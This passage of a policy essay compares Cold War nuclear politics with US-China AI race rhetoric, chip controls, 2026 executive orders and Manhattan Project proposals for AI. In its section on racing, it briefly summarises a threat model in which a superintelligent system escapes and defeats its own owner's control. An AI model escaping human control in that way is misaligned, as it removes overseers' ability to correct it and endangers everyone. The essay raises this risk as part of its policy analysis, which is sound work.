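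The movement may also have helped create a new weapons programme. According to Stimmer, Reagan saw missile defence partly as a way to neutralise the freeze and justify large defence budgets, and Maar argues that the plan let the White House take over the movement's momentum. Reagan had other reasons, including the advice of the physicist Edward Teller and his dislike of relying on the threat of retaliation. But missile defence addressed the fear that the campaigners had stirred up without requiring him to stop building weapons.

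### "Reckless Star Wars schemes"

On 23 March 1983 Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by finding ways to destroy missiles in flight, but he had no detailed plan. The next day Senator Edward Kennedy accused him of "misleading Red Scare tactics and reckless Star Wars schemes", as History Today's *Ronald Reagan and Star Wars* recounts. Other members of Congress made the same comparison that day, and a new Star Wars film was due in May. The administration introduced its own name, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), only in 1984, so for months "Star Wars" was the only short name for the plan.

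Les AuCoin, a Democratic congressman from Oregon, told Stimmer that the label ridiculed the plan but also "communicated the danger" of war. Reagan thought the name was doing harm, and cited a poll in which, he said, about 30% of Americans favoured "Star Wars" and about 90% favoured a defensive shield that could make nuclear weapons obsolete. But the second description also promised a shield that worked, so the name may not explain the gap.

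For *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense*, Graham (1986) collected the questions from 46 national polls on missile defence between 1981 and 1985. People's answers were extremely sensitive to wording, but the label doesn't seem to have been the part that mattered most. These five results are from 1985:

| Month | "Star Wars" used? | What else pollsters mentioned | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
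| January | Yes | Defence against nuclear attack | 52% | 38% |
| January | No | Lasers and particle beams to shoot down missiles | 49% | 44% |
| March | No | Spending billions of dollars | 39% | 56% |
| August | Yes | Defence, but also cost and the arms race | 45% | 47% |
| September | Yes | Only that it was a defence system | 54% | 28% |

Support fell when pollsters mentioned cost, whether or not they used the label. The polls differ in too many ways to rule out that the label had a small effect, like those in most metaphor experiments, but they show nothing close to the 60-point gap that Reagan described.

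The "Star Wars" label didn't stop Reagan from winning the argument on television. After his second debate with Walter Mondale in 1984, people told pollsters by 57% to 23% that Reagan had been more convincing about a "Star Wars" system, a wider lead than his 47% to 37% for the debate as a whole. The pollsters had described the system as one that would destroy all incoming weapons, which probably helped him.

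### Supporters try to take over the label

Reagan's staff looked for a better name. In September 1985 Clare Boothe Luce, a former congresswoman and ambassador, suggested "Strategic Space Shield". Buchanan (1985) passed her suggestion on to the president in *Memorandum From the Assistant to the President and Director of Communications (Buchanan)*. The name didn't catch on, and Fitzwater recalled that nobody could think of anything as catchy as "Star Wars".

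A few supporters embraced the label. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, said of it, "Why not? It's a good movie. Besides, the good guys won." Even Reagan, who objected that his plan was about peace, once added that "the force is with us". George Lucas, the creator of *Star Wars*, sued two groups using the name to promote SDI. In November 1985 a judge ruled that anyone could use it to express a view on the programme.

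History Today claims that by the mid-1980s people generally accepted that the association with the film helped SDI, but Stimmer's interviews suggest otherwise. Most people close to the programme still disliked the label decades later, and Stimmer knew of only three prominent supporters who had tried to use it in SDI's favour.

Stimmer argues that the label "Star Wars" lost its force as an insult because it became so common. To test this, Stimmer took a random sample of 200 articles from *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. In 1984, half of the sampled *Times* articles that used "Star Wars" without the official name used it to criticise the programme. In 1986, none did. By then, the critics' label had become an ordinary name for SDI.

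Members of Congress were more careful with the label than journalists. During a budget debate on 4 June 1985, they used "SDI" 342 times and "Star Wars" 71 times. Bob Mrazek, a New York Democrat, avoided "Star Wars" when he asked the House Appropriations Committee to cut a request for $1.77 billion to $1.09 billion. He needed Republican votes and didn't want to seem to be mocking the programme. The committee agreed to the cut. Republicans used the official name against Democrats, and AuCoin recalled mailings that accused Democrats of opposing the Strategic *Defense* Initiative, with the middle word in italics.

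Congress nearly doubled SDI's funding for the 1986 fiscal year, to about $2.9 billion. Stimmer attributes this partly to the Soviet return to arms talks in Geneva, which supporters credited to SDI. The programme lasted until 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed its office and concentrated on smaller, ground-based defences. Technical problems and the collapse of the Soviet Union explain that change much better than the nickname "Star Wars", which was by then ten years old.

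### Demand, label, organisation and government

The idea of a freeze predated Forsberg. Maar notes that President Johnson had suggested one in the 1960s, and that Senator Mark Hatfield proposed one in 1979 as an amendment to an arms treaty. A simple demand was not enough to start a mass movement, since neither proposal did so.

By 1982 the freeze also had a national organisation, and the public had heard Reagan's officials talk about winning a nuclear war. It is hard to tell which mattered more, because the campaign recruited best when people were most afraid. One early result suggests that organisation did. In November 1980, local activists put a freeze on the ballot in part of western Massachusetts and won in 59 of 62 towns. Reagan was first elected the same day, so anger at what he did as president cannot explain the result. But the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had already raised tensions,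 and part of one state is a poor guide to the country.

Opponents of SDI also organised. A document in the Reagan Library (2024) lists eight groups in a National Campaign to Save the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited defences against missiles. Their demand was harder to explain than a freeze. In September 1985 only 36% of Americans said they had known of the treaty. After pollsters described it, 48% preferred to keep it and 37% preferred to develop Star Wars. The nickname "Star Wars" disparaged the programme without proposing a policy that Congress could enact. The treaty, however, set limits that Congress could enforce, and in late 1987 legislators in effect restricted SDI tests to those that its traditional interpretation allowed.

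The government's attitude is the hardest factor to separate from the others. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons and believed in SDI, so he had his own reasons to welcome talk of abolition and to resist ridicule of SDI. A freeze also needed two willing governments, as would most proposals to pause AI or control its pace. In 1982 Soviet leaders professed interest in a freeze, but Reagan refused. By the time both governments were ready for a major agreement, they wanted reductions rather than a freeze.

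## The race with China in American AI policy

Ronald Reagan refused a nuclear freeze partly because he thought the United States was behind the Soviet Union. American officials and companies have argued against new AI rules on the grounds that the country is ahead of China, and also on the grounds that it might fall behind. They have used the race to argue both for restricting exports of AI chips and for allowing them. Because the same argument has been used to support opposite policies, it can't have determined which one the government chose, but it may have affected when and how the government acted.

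### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. Technology companies soon made use of those fears. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, in 2018 about the misuse of its users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

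In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI had already privately warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI eventually raised billions from Microsoft instead.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, in 2018. In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for more research funding, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, much less than the commission wanted.

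In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. People who had already said they believed in the race helped to make this decision. Several officials who worked on the controls came from the commission or from a Georgetown University think tank with similar views. Three weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible".

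But the government's official reasons for the chip controls didn't depend on a race. It said China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, including nuclear weapons, and to monitor its own people. Such uses could justify controls even if nobody cared which country had the best AI. They don't obviously justify cutting off civilian companies too, a step that fits better with Sullivan's wish for a large lead. However, American officials believed that China's army could get chips from any Chinese company, which would be a reason for broad controls even without a race.

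### SB 1047, DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

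Newsom did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be as dangerous. He had also heard from companies, investors and senior Democrats who thought the bill would hurt California's industry. A year later he signed a weaker law that made large developers publish their safety plans. Competition with China had not eased, so the content of the bills and the opposition to them probably mattered more to him than the race.

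On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, and Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies. But the model can't have caused the revocation, which the Republican platform had promised six months earlier, so Sacks was justifying the decision after the fact.

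Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). In the year after R1's release, Congress passed nothing to match its response to the original Sputnik.

Liu and Widder compared official and public reactions to DeepSeek's R1 model in the United States and China. DeepSeek had trained the model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened so that it could legally sell them in China. Both sides could interpret the use of these chips as support for the policy they already favored. A committee of the House of Representatives treated the model's success as evidence that the export controls had gaps. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, said it showed that the controls had failed and only forced Chinese companies to innovate.

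Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 began with the claim that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It called for fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres, more government use of AI and pressure on states not to regulate it. OpenAI had mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the administration and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

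Race language came before the plan, but most of the plan's features have other possible explanations. Companies in most industries want fewer rules and faster permits, and Trump had promised general deregulation. Some of his advisers also came from the tech industry. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, which sells data and software to AI developers and the Pentagon.

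Congress was less receptive to the race argument than the White House. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with adversaries.

### Did companies sell the race to Washington?

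Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim argue in *When the Chips are Down* (2026) that technology companies and their allies promoted the story of a race to win contracts, investment and lighter regulation. One of the four summarises their evidence in the Transformer article. The day after Trump's inauguration, for instance, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War." Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, a data company whose chief executive makes similar arguments, has won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion.

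The four authors accept that some of these people are sincere. They also describe two groups that wanted different things. Biden's officials listened to Schmidt, Anthropic and several think tanks, some of which had money from the foundation then called Open Philanthropy. Trump's officials are closer to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, and the article is more credible on this point because it criticised its own funder's side.

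This is good evidence that companies spread the story and had access to decision-makers, but weaker evidence that they changed the decisions. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Senate's 99–1 vote is a clear counterexample to that claim. The chip controls also fit poorly with the argument that companies changed policy, because they cost Nvidia sales and the company called them misguided.

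Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, is less concerned with who started the story than with what people use it to justify. He calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that governments give up safety rules in order to stay ahead. In his view it makes sense only on three assumptions:

- A country that moves faster will gain a lasting lead.
- Regulation slows innovation substantially.
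- The security gained from moving faster outweighs the danger from weaker rules.

Abiri rejects all three. He disputes the idea of a lasting lead, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also rejects the claim that rules slow innovation, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors and that environmental standards helped create electric car companies such as Tesla. On security, he warns that unregulated AI could help people spread disinformation or make biological weapons, which would endanger the winning country as well as its rivals.

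Abiri's evidence is strongest on the first assumption, though a small gap on a test can hide a larger one in military use. Whether the second holds depends on the rule. A badly designed licence could delay a model by months, and the example of cars doesn't show otherwise. His argument is also mostly about whether the sacrifice is wise, rather than why a government would make it. A government could make the same mistake because its donors disliked regulation, without ever thinking about China.

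Defenders of the policies reply that the rivalry is real. Chinese state-linked hackers known as Salt Typhoon may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American, and such hackers are still inside critical American infrastructure, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes serious campaigns to copy American models by training Chinese ones on their output, though it says the campaigns don't fully explain China's progress.

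Abiri agrees that AI raises real security problems. These are good reasons to protect networks and control some chips, whether or not there is a race, but poor reasons to loosen copyright or ban state AI laws. Even real threats don't reliably determine policy. In December 2025, the administration paused plans to punish China for the Salt Typhoon attacks because officials feared that doing so would endanger a trade deal.

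### The executive order that Trump postponed

The best-documented case of a race argument affecting AI oversight is from May 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Officials spent weeks drafting an executive order in response. It would have let companies voluntarily give the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated their support, and Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May.

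Trump cancelled the signing ceremony for an executive order on AI about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already flying to Washington. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, had called Trump that morning. He reportedly argued that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and hand China the lead, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Elon Musk and Zuckerberg also called Trump, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Both run companies that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

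Race arguments therefore helped to delay the order, if Trump meant what he said and the reports of the call are right. But he had other reasons to hesitate. AI companies had complained that 90 days was too long, and officials were fighting over whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should test models. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Polls suggested that most Republicans wanted the government to test models, so public opinion doesn't explain the delay.

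Fear of foreign rivals also led some officials to argue for more oversight. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a report of three factions in the administration. One, which included Sacks, favoured innovation. Another, led by Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted tighter limits on models such as Mythos because adversaries could use them as weapons. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted the voluntary system.

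Wiles and Bessent soon revived the order. Executives at several large AI companies had told the White House that it couldn't put off a decision forever, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the text "nearly identical" to a leaked draft.

The main change was to shorten the period of government access from 90 days to 30. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), this period comes before a company releases a model to "other trusted partners". Like the May draft, the order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

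At most, the race argument delayed the order by twelve days and shortened a voluntary review by 60 days. Its effect was probably smaller, because some companies had wanted a 14-day limit for their own reasons. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interprets the change as a compromise between officials worried about cyberattacks and those worried about innovation and the American lead. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, one of the firm's directors said Sacks had won the battle over the delay but lost the war.

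The order also removed an obstacle to cooperation. WIRED reported that Bessent's plans to discuss a similar system with China had been on hold until the administration settled its domestic policy.

Trump remained hostile to stronger measures. Rendall and colleagues note that in September, after the heads of leading labs called for a slowdown, he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that another draft order, which would have had AI companies set up a body to regulate themselves, stalled.

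### One metaphor and two chip policies

The strongest evidence against a simple causal story is that Biden and Trump both wanted to win the race but drew different conclusions about chips. Their officials disagreed about where the finish line was:

| | Biden's officials | Trump's officials |
|---|---|---|
| How to win | Reach AGI before China | Get the world to use American technology |
| What would help China | Access to advanced American chips | A market for its own chips and software |
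| Policy | Restrict sales | Promote exports, including some chips to China |
| A company that agreed | Anthropic | Nvidia |

If the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, selling chips to China helps a rival win the race. But Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and Sacks said that winning means the world runs on American technology. On that view, when a Chinese company buys from Nvidia, China's own chipmakers lose a customer.

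The race metaphor can't settle this disagreement, because it implies a finish line without specifying where it is. Officials' beliefs about AGI shaped their chip policy more than the metaphor did. The word "race" may even have obscured the change, since both administrations could describe their policies as ways to beat China.

Trump's officials didn't follow their own theory consistently either. The administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then decided to resume them that summer, around the time it published a plan with "Winning the Race" on its cover. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that national security experts reacted badly to the decision. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much better H200 to approved Chinese customers, and said the government would take a quarter of the revenue. Money and trade negotiations explain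 these reversals better than any theory of how to win.

Race language may still have mattered by limiting what officials could propose. Under both presidents, officials had to defend even mild policies by saying that these would keep the country ahead. In the order signed in June 2026, a promise to enhance America's "global AI dominance" comes before any request to test models. The effect on proposals is hard to prove, however, because those that officials never made leave few records.

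### What China says it wants

China's published plans don't describe a race to AGI. Its AI+ Initiative, the main national strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It concentrates on using AI throughout the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require.

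Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, including its IPO, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that China is competing in innovation and in platforms that others build on, and that the United States is wrong to treat this as a simple race.

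These priorities could reflect a shortage of chips as much as a lack of interest. A country that can't buy enough advanced chips has good reason to emphasise cheap models and practical uses, and might change its plans if it could buy more. A secret programme also wouldn't appear in published plans.

Chinese officials and journalists use race language too. The 2017 plan set a goal of world leadership, and Xinhua celebrated R1 for putting China ahead. According to Asia Times, state media said in 2026 that the Trump administration wanted talks on AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier claim that almost everyone promoting the race story is in the West therefore looks too strong for the general idea of a contest, though it is more plausible for the specific idea of a race to AGI.

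The two governments have also begun to behave more like rivals. In mid-2025, free access to the best models was one sign that there was no real race. By July 2026, according to Quartz (2026), American officials were considering limiting the use of Chinese models, and Chinese officials were discussing limiting foreign access to their best ones. This could be the self-fulfilling effect that critics of race language predicted, or a reaction to models like Mythos, which gave governments a new reason for caution.

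### Talks in the autumn of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when they met in Washington in September, they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for dealing with incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

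On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

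Race language did not prevent these agreements or the Outer Space Treaty, but in both cases the countries involved gave up little. The United States tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump used the same visit to oppose global rules on AI while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Nothing the two leaders announced would slow either country's AI companies.

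The language may have made cooperation harder at lower levels. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but experiments on Americans would not detect the effect it describes.

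### An experiment with an artificial race

Competition can affect safety whatever people call it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied this by pairing people online and having each run a company that was developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. The player ahead at the end won a large prize, or split it if the players tied.

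Unsafe choices added to the risk of a setback, which could cost a winner or tied player everything they had earned in the game:

risk = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 60% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants.

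Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players who were level and had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

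The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so other researchers need to test them again. The patterns also don't show that a rival's choice caused the next one, since both depend on everything that had happened earlier in the game. The study didn't directly test the effect of race language, either. The groups differed only in the maximum risk. Everyone had a rival, and nobody played the same game described without the competition.

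If the patterns are real, a false claim that a country is behind could still do harm, because people who believe it may take more risks to catch up. That would not explain why Trump put off the order in May 2026, since he gave the American lead as his reason.

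## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

Several American officials have looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, for a way to win the AI race. In 2024 a congressional commission asked for a Manhattan Project to develop AGI. In February 2025 the energy secretary spoke of a second Manhattan Project, and that November President Trump compared his new Genesis Mission to the first. As with the earlier plans for cancer and energy, the name alone doesn't show whether officials copied the original project's structure.

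### The 2024 recommendation and "Manhattan Project 2"

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* put the AGI programme first among its ten key recommendations. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted AI equipment to have a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which requires suppliers to fill those orders first.

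The commissioners' proposed rating resembles a power the Manhattan Project had. One of General Groves's first acts, in September 1942, was to get the power to claim top wartime priority for scarce materials. But the commissioners' recommendation named no agency, site, budget or deadline, and it left the work to private companies. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea of racing to superintelligence had not yet had much influence on American military or industrial policy.

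Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. He was visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which ran a pilot reactor for making plutonium during the Second World War. His department also posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The Energy Department inherited the original project's laboratories, so it has an obvious interest in the comparison. Wright was describing a contest that companies had already begun, and he announced no new programme.

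### The Genesis Mission beside the original

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one platform, where AI models would help researchers test ideas and run experiments. The order does not mention artificial general intelligence, which was the goal of the programme that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had proposed.

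| Feature | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A working atomic bomb | 26 scientific challenges, and twice the research productivity within a decade |
| Authority | One general ran the whole project | The energy secretary runs it, and the president's science adviser coordinates other agencies |
| Money | $2.2 billion by 1946, hidden in War Department budgets | More than $5 billion committed by about 15 agencies, and $2.5 billion by industry |
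| Secrecy | Most of Congress knew nothing | Open calls for proposals and public lists of awards |
| Partners | Contractors and universities, with British and Canadian help | About 70 organisations in a consortium, and Japan |
| Pace | As fast as possible, in wartime | A first demonstration within 270 days, then about a decade of work |

The widest gap is in money and the power to spend it. The Manhattan Project could spend almost without limit, but Trump's order states seven times that its instructions depend on the money Congress provides. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in 2027, and both chambers refused (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*). A Senate committee instead proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work. At its peak, the Manhattan Project used 0.4%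 of GDP, which would be about $125 billion a year today, more than 250 times the committee's figure.

The $5 billion from other agencies narrows that gap only a little, and it is unclear how much of that money is new. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Industry's $2.5 billion is partly computing time and access to models rather than cash.

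The goals are also much more varied than those of the Manhattan Project, which funded several methods at once, but all for building an atomic bomb. The Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects by October 2026. According to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), 12 of them share $159 million. One will simulate a fusion device, and another will collect RNA structures to help scientists engineer hardier crops.

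The Genesis order requires the department to vet outside users and protect classified data, but it also invites foreign collaboration. In June 2026, the department began a $1 billion research effort with Japan, according to the Potomac Officers Club.

CAFE, a legal affairs outlet, objects that the government owned the bomb, whereas the order postpones setting the terms on which companies can profit from Genesis. That is a fair difference, although companies also did much of the Manhattan Project's work. DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. CAFE also questions whether a president should launch something on this scale without a law. Gil told reporters that the mission needs more research money and a bipartisan law to last, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

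For the Genesis Mission, the Manhattan Project was mostly a label. The White House seems to have treated it as one, because its *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), published the day Trump signed the order, described the programme as inspired by Apollo. The Energy Department had already proposed a similar AI programme, FASST, under Biden in 2024, so officials didn't need Trump's comparison to think of it. Genesis's actual inheritance from the 1940s is the national laboratories, which would have been there anyway. Despite the label, Congress hasn't paid for anything like the original, although the comparison may have helped to attract partners.

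### The case for a real one

Some people want the government to go much further than Genesis. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that the United States and its allies must get it first. He also thought start-ups could not protect their models from foreign spies and that the government would have to take over.

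The strongest argument for a Manhattan Project for AI is security. American technology companies need protection from foreign intelligence services, which a government is better placed to provide. Their need for public money is less clear, since they already spend more on AI in a year than the whole Manhattan Project cost, even after adjusting for inflation. However, the original project's record weakens the security argument, because Soviet spies obtained some of its key secrets.

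Supporters can also argue that nobody elected the people who now decide when to release powerful models. Gibbons compares the head of an AI company, who can make a decision that eventually harms millions of people, to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. But she also notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Moving the decision from a chief executive to a president would make it more accountable, but it might still leave one person in charge.

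Other admirers of the Manhattan Project don't want a crash programme. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons are talent and steady research funding, and that China is applying them better than the United States. Steady funding is an odd lesson to take from a project that lasted about four years, and choosing it shows how freely people can interpret the precedent.

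### Private companies and public bombs

Critics say the comparison gets the basic facts of AI development wrong. Gibbons points out that companies release AI models to the public, and she quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent. The historian Adam Tooze (2026) attributes the difference to political economy in a *Financial Times* column, which *Al Bayan* translated into Arabic as "AI is not the new Manhattan Project". The Manhattan Project was a model of state industrial policy and began an era of publicly funded science. AI grew out of search engines and advertising, and companies funded it first from their own cash and increasingly through Wall Street.

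Tooze finds the Manhattan Project comparison falsely reassuring because it suggests scientists and officials wrestling with their consciences, when the main actors in AI are businesspeople with large conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development, people immediately suspected them of trying to protect their market position. Tooze acknowledges that weapons contractors also had an interest in the nuclear arms race and worked to keep Washington alarmed.

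This is a good objection to the label but a weaker one to the proposal. People who want the government to take over AI development want this because it is private now. The criticism applies more to the commission, which wanted to call the programme a Manhattan Project while leaving companies to build AGI under contract.

The nuclear comparison can also mislead people about the danger. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, warns that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Tooze points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities, but weapons that could threaten civilisation came only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

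### Why winning might not be worth it

Katzke and Futerman take the racers' assumptions as given and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. If so, a race has three dangers:

- **War.** China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it before it succeeded.
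- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. A decisive lead probably requires very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop controls.
- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the system could overpower the rest of the American government, which would defeat the aim of protecting democracy.

Secrecy doesn't solve the first problem. If China can spy on the project, it can copy the results and keep up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. The United States could avoid both outcomes if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing.

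Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, shown here for one of the two states:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The state should therefore hold back if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

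That threshold depends heavily on the value assigned to racing alone, which is 2 here. If it were 9, the state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If it were above 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks superintelligence is easy to control and that America would use it well could reasonably choose a value above 10. The argument is therefore weaker against confident racers than the paper's title suggests, but it shows that they need to be confident about much more than getting there first.

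Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a self-interested state would race despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it would race. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision, so much depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

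The argument will not persuade people who reject its first assumption. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, winning the race would matter less, and there would be much less reason for a crash programme.

### Would rivals sabotage it?

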